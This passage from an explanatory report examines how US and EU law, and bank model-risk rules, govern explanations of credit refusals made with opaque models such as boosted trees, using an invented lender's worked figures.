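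This argument would also rule out scorecards, because the two methods in the official commentary can rank the same applicant's reasons differently, and the CFPB accepts both. The 2022 circular barred lenders from using complex models when they could not give accurate reasons, which implies that lenders who can give accurate reasons may use them.

The other reading, that the law requires accurate reasons however the lender derives them, therefore fits the text better. But accuracy is harder to show with boosted trees than with a scorecard. Anyone with the scorecard and the averages can check the reasons by subtraction. Boosted trees have no points to subtract, so the lender can't show that SHAP's results are "substantially similar" to those of an accepted method. It needs other evidence, and the regulation doesn't specify what would be enough.

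FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test whether commercial and open-source explanation tools can supply such evidence for both simple and complex credit models. Some of the tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, but none did best on every test, and the results depended on how people chose and used them. This is evidence that accurate notices are possible with complex models, but a lender can't rely on a popular tool without testing it on its own model.

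The invented lender could test its stated reasons by replacing the inputs named in each refused applicant's notice with values typical of people who barely passed, then running the trees again. If the estimated risk usually fell to about 8%, the reasons would explain most of what had raised it. If it stayed well above the cut-off for thousands of people, the lender would have to find out why. Some applicants might have more than four serious problems, and others might have received the wrong reasons.

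The test shows that the named inputs matter together, but not that each one does. To check each input, the lender could restore them one at a time. If it still couldn't support its notices, it could legally use only the additive model. That would cost it $360,000 a year in extra defaults, less whatever it saved by not having to validate explanations.

### Whether the reasons tell the applicant what to change

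In the worked example of a refusal, a notice listing "card utilisation" and "recent missed payment" would satisfy the rule. It would be most useful if the missed payment was the bank's mistake, because the applicant would then know what to dispute.

If the facts are right, the notice helps him much less. Paying off card debt could get him the loan, but the notice doesn't state how much he would have to pay off.

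A notice based on the scorecard could be just as vague, because the same rule applies. But the lender could easily add the missing information. If the lowest band of card utilisation earns 40 points, moving into it would raise the applicant's total from 79 to 107. With the boosted trees, the lender would have to search for a change in the applicant's data that would reverse the refusal.

Because the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted, an accurate notice could mislead. Boosted trees might rate someone as riskier because their credit history is unusually long, perhaps through a quirk in the data. The notice would list "length of credit history", and almost anyone would take that to mean it was too short. A lender can prevent this by constraining the model so that raising an input can only move the predicted risk in one direction, or by explaining in the notice how the factor counted,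 which the rule does not require.

Some true reasons also make poor advice. Someone whose notice lists the age of their car could borrow to buy a newer one and become a worse risk. The Senate committee that backed the 1976 amendments hoped notices would educate consumers, but Regulation B only requires lenders to state the factors that counted in the decision. Those may not be factors an applicant can sensibly change.

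### The effects test and less discriminatory models

A notice concerns one person's file, so it can't reveal that a model refuses one group far more often than another. Regulation B used to address this through the "effects test", also called disparate impact, which came from employment law. A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless less harmful means could reasonably have met that need equally well.

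The last part of the test gave lenders a reason to compare models. The invented lender has two versions of its boosted trees that both have a default rate of 4.6% but disagree about 6,000 applicants. Each version approves 60,000 people. Suppose 20,000 of the applicants are Black, and the first version approves 9,400 of them while the second approves 10,400. Under the effects test, the lender would have had trouble defending the first version, because the second met its business need equally well. Research on Rashomon sets suggests that such alternatives are often available, and FinRegLab found in its tests that automated searches could produce a wider choice of them than older methods.

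The comparison is harder if the fairer model predicts slightly less well. If the additive model had approved more Black applicants than either version, the lender could have argued that a model with a 4.7% default rate did not meet its need as well as one with a 4.6% rate. A court would have had to decide whether $360,000 a year justified approving fewer Black applicants.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April and in force since 21 July 2026, removed the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The CFPB argued that the act's text lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court had found in employment and housing law. The old regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which the CFPB considers too weak to make up for the missing language. The agency also worried that fear of liability would lead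 lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies, and discourage them from trying new methods.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many critics said the test mattered more as lenders adopted AI. An industry group replied that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy. That is a fair point about a model that loses money by refusing good borrowers. But the two versions of the boosted trees are equally profitable, so the lender has no financial reason to prefer the one that approves 1,000 more Black applicants, or even to look for it.

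The new rule may also discourage some lenders from comparing how many Black applicants each version of a model approves. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes the new commentary, which still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if the lender intends to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A lender that chose the second version because it approved more Black applicants might worry about being accused of this. It could answer that the model treats every applicant by the same rules and never uses race, but it might decide it was safest not to run the comparison.

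### Lawsuits, housing law and the states

The courts may restore the effects test. In May 2026 two housing and community groups and two companies sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" is the same language the Supreme Court relied on in the leading employment case. The article predicts that the lower courts will agree with the plaintiffs, but that they would have a harder time in the Supreme Court, which has never decided the question.

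The plaintiffs did not ask for an injunction to keep the rule from taking effect. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and the losing side will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October. Lenders often keep a credit model for three years or more, so one chosen now could still be in use when the litigation ends.

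Other laws against disparate impact apply in the meantime. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. NCLC says the act applies to mortgages, other loans secured on a home, and loans to improve or maintain one. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but the court based its decision on the statute. Most of the invented lender's personal loans would fall outside the act, though a loan to repair a roof might not.

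State laws matter more for this lender. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. A lender that does business in such a state and uses one model nationwide therefore still has reason to look for less discriminatory versions of it.

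In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that one of them used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, and the state alleged that it had sent some people inaccurate reasons for their refusals. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The college default rate was a single number that anyone could have read and questioned. To explain its refusals accurately, Earnest would have had to tell refused graduates that other students' defaults had counted against them.

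## The right to an explanation in the European Union

If the invented lender offered its loans in the European Union, three laws could require it to explain its refusals. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted in two cases about credit scores. A revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The AI Act contains a third right to an explanation, but its start date is unclear.

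| Law | Decisions it covers | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Those made solely by automated means, with a legal or similarly significant effect | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to give their view and a review |
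| AI Act | Those based on the output of a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

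The ban does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Both articles apply to any automatic refusal, whether the lender uses a scorecard or boosted trees.

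### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

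The CJEU disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it in this way.

The court was trying to ensure that applicants like OQ could get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, she could not have demanded one from SCHUFA, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

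One difficulty with this solution is that the score's legal status depends on how someone else uses it. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, while another treats the score as one of ten considerations. The agency seems to make a decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's, even though it does the same calculation for both. The court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. It also left the German court to decide whether an exception applied. That court had serious doubts about the most likely exception, because German law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

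The invented lender calculates its own scores and automatically refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 8%, so Article 22 would cover it even without the SCHUFA judgment. Having a clerk confirm each refusal would not necessarily change this. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains that a decision still counts as automated unless the person involved has the training and authority to depart from the system's recommendation.

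### The ten-euro phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). When CK asked how D&B had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

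An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that D&B had not explained enough. D&B gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already complied. CK went back to court. The judges in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B should disclose at least

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
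- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether D&B's account was true.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her tell which of her data D&B used. The court tied this to her right to contest the decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision.

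Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. But a company must still explain a calculation that is complex. The court suggested that for a credit profile, the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

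The words "actually applied" matter because D&B's account did not fit the refusal. The CJEU held that if D&B had assessed CK in two ways and only one produced a good score, D&B must explain the difference.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

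This partly answers the objection by Bordt and colleagues that an applicant can't check an explanation written by the company that refused them. CK may never see D&B's formula, but a judge can obtain it and ask an expert to compare it with what D&B told her. The process can be very slow, though, and few people would persist for years over a phone contract. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first found in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

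A lender that buys a model may not have the information a court asks for, so it should make sure before signing the contract that the vendor will supply it.

### Which explanations of boosted trees could be enough

D&B's model may well have been a scorecard. The expert's list refers to a value for each factor and to intervals of data that receive the same value, which is how a scorecard works. If it was one, the model was opaque to CK only because D&B kept it secret. Neither judgment directly settles what a lender must do when its own staff can't understand the model.

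Giving an applicant a printout of several hundred trees would clearly fail, for the same reason as giving them a formula. SHAP shares are shorter, but whether they describe the procedure "actually applied" is debatable. The trees do not calculate these shares when they score someone, and changing the reference applicant changes the main reason for the refused applicant in the worked example. On a strict reading of the judgment, SHAP describes the result but not how the model reached it.

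A looser reading seems more plausible, because the court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. A lender can do that by rerunning the model, without understanding how it works internally. The court also cited official guidelines that don't require a company to disclose the full algorithm. On this reading, an explanation of an opaque model is acceptable if it is true and helps the applicant contest the refusal.

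Counterfactuals are the safest choice for the boosted trees, since a court's expert can check them by running the model on the altered file. But one counterfactual may not be enough. If the lender told the refused applicant only that it would have approved him without the missed payment, he would not learn that his card debt also mattered. The lender should probably list the data it used, name the factors that mattered most, and give several changes that would have reversed the decision. This would fit on a page with 20 inputs, but it would be hard to make the list both complete and concise with Nubank's 291 inputs and hundreds of transactions.

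The additive model would meet even the strict reading, because the lender could show the applicant how much each input added to his score. The boosted trees save $360,000 a year compared with that model. If 5% of the 40,000 people refused each year asked for an explanation, the saving would come to $180 per request. That would pay for a few hours of staff time, so ordinary requests might not use up the saving. A handful of court cases with expert witnesses could.

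It is also unsettled whether the contract exception covers an opaque model when a readable one does almost as well. The lender could reasonably claim to need automation to handle 100,000 applications a year, but the additive model is automated too. The law may change before a court decides this. According to DORDA, an Austrian law firm, the reform package the European Commission presented in November 2025 also covers the GDPR.

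The European right differs from the American duty mainly in its aim. US lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal but need not explain how each one affected the decision, while the GDPR requires enough explanation for the applicant to challenge the decision.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The revised directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision isn't fully automated, as when a loan officer looks at a score and then decides. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, which would include loans the size of the invented lender's. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives its starting date as 20 November 2026, but each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and the details may differ.

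Applicants can request human intervention. According to Guillem Izquierdo in *Los derechos del consumidor*, this means they can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, express their point of view, and ask for a review of the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing.

A review would achieve nothing if staff ran the boosted trees again on the same file. The reviewer must be able to correct the file or consider something that isn't in it, such as a letter from a new employer. As with other appeals, the additive model would make it easier to settle a complaint that one fact counted too heavily.

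The directive also limits the data a lender may use. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the data must be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate, and lenders may not treat social networks as an external source. A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs may find it hard to show that each one is necessary, especially if it can't tell how the model uses them.

### The AI Act and its delay

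The AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and technical documentation on high-risk AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud. The list also includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list, but the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has issued an opinion on insurers' other uses of AI.

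Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the right covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the outcome, even if a human makes the final decision. They acknowledge that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for this right.

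The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for consumer loans. It could matter more in life and health insurance, which the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover. If an underwriter seriously considers a model's estimate and then sets the price herself, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably don't apply, but Article 86 could.

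In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for credit and insurance systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards, guidance and national authorities not being ready.

The postponement does not appear to affect Article 86, because it covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026, and people already have the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that no credit model will legally be high-risk until December 2027.

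The lender could also cite Article 111. As amended, it exempts private operators from the Act for high-risk systems already in service when the high-risk rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. The Act's outright bans still apply. If the exemption covers Article 86, a lender that launched its boosted trees before December 2027 and kept the same design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. It is unclear whether retraining the trees on new loans would count as a significant change. The lender would still have to explain its refusals under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, which have no exemption for older models.

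## Getting an opaque model approved inside a bank

The lender's own staff have to approve its boosted trees before it can use them to refuse anyone. In this procedure, which banks call model risk management, the developers submit a model, people who did not build it look for faults, and a manager or committee decides whether the bank may use it and for what purposes. The bank needs grounds for relying on the model in 100,000 decisions a year, whereas an applicant wants the reasons for one refusal.

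### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

Until recently, a US national bank would have followed guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. Six months earlier, CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, had asked the government for a more "innovation-centric" approach.

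The most important change for an opaque model concerns conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design makes sense, apart from whether its outputs prove right. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that guidelines like the 2011 one require a model's documentation to set out its theory, assumptions and logic. Developers can describe how boosting works, but not the logic of the several hundred trees it produces. In its new guidance, the Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Interpretability measures presumably include SHAP.

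The OCC also withdrew a handbook for examiners that had extended the 2011 guidance to AI. Under the handbook, if a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether its level of explainability suited its use. A good validator would still check this, but the new guidance doesn't require it.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The lender makes $600 million of loans a year, so even if every loan stayed on its books for five years, it would hold only $3 billion of loans. But the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, and this lender would use one model to choose all its borrowers.

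The guidance is also not enforceable by itself. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner would therefore need grounds beyond a skipped validation step to criticise the lender.

This may change less than it seems to. The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered SR 11-7 a rule even though the agencies that issued it had called it guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. Lawyers expect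 mortgage brokers to face similar questions, according to *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026).

Other recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. For now, the lender's best reason to check its model thoroughly is that a hidden error would lose the lender money.

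### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request had not appeared in the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026) by 4 December or in its *2026 bulletins* (2026) by 2 December.

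The OCC has instead given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, announced on 4 November in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers existing technology, because the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", citing a recent executive order. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so they still cover boosted trees. It is less clear how examiners would classify a model like Visa's, which learned to predict each cardholder's next transaction, if a bank used it to estimate default. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

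### Inventory and risk rating

The lender first enters the boosted trees in its model inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing, and then rates their risk. The Federal Reserve guidance separates a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of its assumptions, from its materiality. Materiality depends on how much business the model affects and how important its purpose is.

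The lender's additive model and its boosted trees have the same materiality, since either would be used to select $600 million of loans a year. They also use the same records. But the trees are more complex, so they get a higher risk rating and more rigorous checks.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that if a bank uses an unexplainable model for an important purpose, the model will probably get a high rating, which makes the bank apply its requirements more intensively, including those on explainability. The odd result is that the explainability requirements are strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. The additive model, which the lender's staff could explain in an afternoon, would get a lighter review.

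Extra scrutiny helps with most risks. If a model's data are poor, closer checks will find errors that someone can correct. But no amount of checking will make a model of several hundred decision trees readable, so a bank that applied its explainability standard strictly would have to reject it, however accurate it was.

The arrangement can still be defended because it makes opaque models more expensive. Developers who expect a longer review for an opaque model have a reason to try a readable one first, as Rudin wants them to. If checking the boosted trees took two extra validators at $180,000 a year each, the cost would cancel out the lender's $360,000 advantage from using them over the additive model. That result is sensible here, but it would be bad if the opaque model were far better than any readable one.

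The UK's rules build this effect into the rating. The principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority issued in May 2023 list lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex. Canada's Guideline E-23, due to take effect in May 2027, gives banks more room to vary the amount of explanation according to how a model is used. An earlier draft expected validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand the model. Under either set of rules, the lender would probably check its boosted trees more thoroughly than its additive model, but the Canadian guideline makes it easier to argue that a low-stakes opaque model needs little explanation.

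The OCC's November framework comes closer to removing the oddity. It suggests that banks rate AI by the consequences of failure, how freely it can act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. On that basis, the lender's two models would get much the same rating, although Morrison Foerster includes explainability among the other factors a bank might consider. The drawback is that developers would have less reason to prefer the readable model.

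### Development evidence and independent challenge

The developers should begin their evidence by stating what the model is for. The boosted trees would estimate the chance of default within 24 months on a $10,000 personal loan, for applicants like those in the lender's tests. The lender would need a further review before using the same scores to set interest rates, because pricing depends more on calibration. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it.

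The rest of the evidence comes from checks the lender has already made, such as testing the model on later loans and confirming when each value was recorded. The developers should also report how many versions of it they tried.

Other staff then have to challenge the developers' work. According to the guidance, they can do this effectively only if they have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. Influence may be the hardest of these for a small bank to provide. A junior validator can find a serious fault and still be unable to stop a launch that the head of lending has promised to the board.

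The guidance also says that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff. This helps a lender that can't afford a separate validation department. It also makes it easier for a bank to let the developers' close colleagues do the review and call it independent.

The validator should first insist that the developers compare the boosted trees with the best readable model, rather than with the old scorecard, which they will naturally choose. This comparison cuts the saving to $360,000 a year.

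Business staff should also be able to challenge a model's assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense, as they were meant to under the 2011 guidance. A loan officer who doubts an estimate from the additive model can look at the curves and say which one seems wrong. If the estimate came from the boosted trees, the officer can report it, but someone else will have to run further tests to find the cause.

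### Conceptual soundness without a readable design

A validator can judge the additive model's design by checking whether each curve makes sense. With the boosted trees, the validator can still examine the parts of the design that people chose, such as the inputs, the definition of default and any constraints. If the developers have forced the estimated risk to rise with the number of missed payments, the validator can confirm this without reading the trees.

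Plots can show some of what the trees learned on their own. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention individual conditional expectation plots, which show how one person's estimate changes as one input varies. The validator takes a real applicant's file, raises card utilisation from 0% to 100% in steps, runs the model at each step and draws a line through the results. After several hundred applicants, the validator might find that most lines rise but those for people with very long credit histories fall, a difference that an average of all the lines could hide. The developers should then be able to suggest a reason for it.

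These plots can reveal problems that nobody suspected. If the lender's reminder calls to past defaulters had led the trees to associate a previous default with lower risk, a validator who plotted every input would see the estimated risk fall when a previous default was added to a file. But each plot changes only one input, so it may miss a fault that appears only when three inputs change together. Some of the altered files may also describe people who could not exist.

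Benchmarking the boosted trees against the additive model is weaker evidence of a sound design. Agreement about an applicant is only mildly reassuring, because both models learned from the same records and may have learned the same mistake. When they disagree, benchmarking can't show which is right, yet those disagreements are the only reason to prefer the trees. Benchmarking is more useful for deciding what to examine. The validator could pick the 200 applicants on whom the models differ most and ask experienced loan officers whether the trees' estimates are defensible.

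The new guidance makes an opaque model easier to approve, but the validator will know less about its design than about the additive model's. The lender should make up for this by testing the outputs more thoroughly.

### Outcomes analysis and sign-off

Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. The validator should decide beforehand how large an error would count against the model. Suppose the boosted trees gave each of 5,000 past borrowers a 6% chance of default, for a total of 300 expected defaults. If the estimates were right and the borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would fall between 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. If 360 people defaulted, the developers would have to find out why the model underestimated this group's risk.

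The validator must wait 24 months for the full results of the random approvals to check the boosted trees on applicants whom the scorecard refused but the trees would approve. Federal Reserve guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is finished, for example to meet an urgent business need, if the bank considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. An extra $360,000 a year is not an urgent need, so the lender could use its additive model while it waits.

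The person who signs off can approve the model, reject it, or approve it for a narrower use, with limits and rules for shutting it off. The approval record should state that nobody has traced how the boosted trees reach their estimates, and describe the tests the lender relied on instead. Otherwise, staff who take over the model later may assume that someone had worked out how it reaches its estimates.

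### The proposal for explainability waivers

In a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators should openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. Borrowing from the European Banking Authority, they suggest that regulators could start by requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Developers could do this by showing how much the model improves on simpler challenger models in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

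The more consequential step would be to waive part of the explainability standard for a complex model whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban on such models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk well and serving customers better. The waiver would apply only if the model fell short of the standard by a limited amount, and regulators would consider how risky its use was. The bank would also need safeguards, such as

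- frequent tests of whether the model's results stay consistent, including tests by outsiders
- stronger human oversight and data governance
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it could seriously harm the bank or its customers.

The lender's boosted trees might not qualify, because their advantage over the additive model is not unambiguous. In the lender's test of 20,000 applications, the 12,000 people the additive model approves would include 564 defaulters, compared with 552 for the boosted trees. If each model approves 600 people whom the other refuses, and 42 of the additive model's 600 default compared with 30 of the trees' 600, the standard error of the difference is about 8.2. The 95% interval then runs from 28 fewer defaults with the boosted trees to 4 more.

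A larger test could settle this. If the default rates in these two groups are right, the lender would need about 74,000 applications, roughly nine months' worth, for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. It would also need to know how many of the applicants it refused would have defaulted. Even then, the boosted trees would prevent only 60 defaults among 60,000 loans, and the proposal does not specify how large an improvement must be to count as significant.

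The boosted trees have a stronger case when compared with the old scorecard, because the interval ran from 22 to 74 fewer defaults. A bank that wants a waiver therefore has a reason to compare its model with a weak challenger. Regulators could reduce this risk by having the validator build the challenger, or at least choose the method.

The two main conditions for a waiver may also conflict. Boosted trees with 20 constrained inputs come closer to meeting an explainability standard than a transformer that reads raw transactions, but they may also improve less on a good additive model. The models that offer the largest improvement could therefore be too hard to explain to qualify for a waiver.

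SR 26-2 contains no such waiver, but it is more permissive in that it lets a US bank support an opaque model's conceptual soundness with interpretability measures or benchmarking, without requiring the model to clearly outperform a simpler one. The proposal by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would at least make the bank show that it gained something by giving up an interpretable model.

### Models that set a bank's capital

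Supervisors have more reason for caution when a bank uses a model to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses first. A bank loses money if its credit model underestimates risk, but a capital model that underestimates risk lets the bank operate with less capital, which may suit its shareholders until large losses arrive.

In a 2001 paper on letting banks use their own models, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wrote that a black box the bank's staff did not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process". Its Basel III reforms later restricted banks' own models by removing the most advanced options for certain categories of risk and setting minimums for some models' inputs and results.

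An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose a bank's total requirement would be $40 million under the standard formula and $25 million under its own models. Basel III sets the floor at 72.5% of the standard total, so the bank would need $29 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allow them only for certain exposures. With a floor of 85%, the bank would need $34 million. A stricter floor limits the harm if the model underestimates risk, but also reduces the bank's reward for building a better model.

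Capital rules also require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have pointed out that AI can give unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. A bank could then have to choose between the more accurate estimate and the one its supervisor will accept.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk, so the rules have not excluded it altogether. This is limited evidence that supervisors will accept opaque models, because machine learning also includes readable methods such as additive models and small decision trees.

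### Models from vendors

A bank that buys a model may be unable to examine its design because the vendor keeps it secret. Half of the firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. Regulators differ on what a bank should do about this:

| Rules | What they say about vendor models |
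|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | The bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking |
| Japan, 2021 | The bank may have to validate the model with the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates, 2022 | A model the firm does not fully understand is not fit for purpose |
| United States, 2026 | The bank should learn about the model's design, data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with outcomes |

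The UAE rule is the strictest. It would bar a bank from using even a ten-line scorecard if the vendor refused to disclose the weights, which gives vendors a good reason to disclose them. But nobody fully understands tabular foundation models like TabPFN-3, even with the weights disclosed, so the rule, read literally, would ban them however well they performed.

The American approach lets a bank buy a better model than it could build, but the bank may then rely on a design it has never seen. Staff can find some faults without the vendor's code by using sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input and record how the output changes. This analysis can't show whether the vendor trained the model on borrowers like the bank's own, so the bank should require that information in the contract.

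The American rules on vendors may change again. On 11 September 2026, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on managing the risks of outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

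## Getting an opaque model accepted by insurance regulators

If the invented lender also sold car insurance, it might need a state official's permission to use a new pricing model. US lenders don't normally need a regulator's approval before they launch a credit model, but in many states an insurer must file its rating plan with the state insurance department. The rating plan contains the rules and numbers the insurer uses to calculate each customer's premium.

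### What the law requires of a rate

Some states require prior approval, so the insurer can't use a rating plan until the regulator accepts it. Others let the insurer start charging the new rates when it files them or shortly before. Some require approval only for large changes, and some require no filing. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper from the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), lists these types of law. The NAIC has no authority over insurers, but states often follow its guidance.

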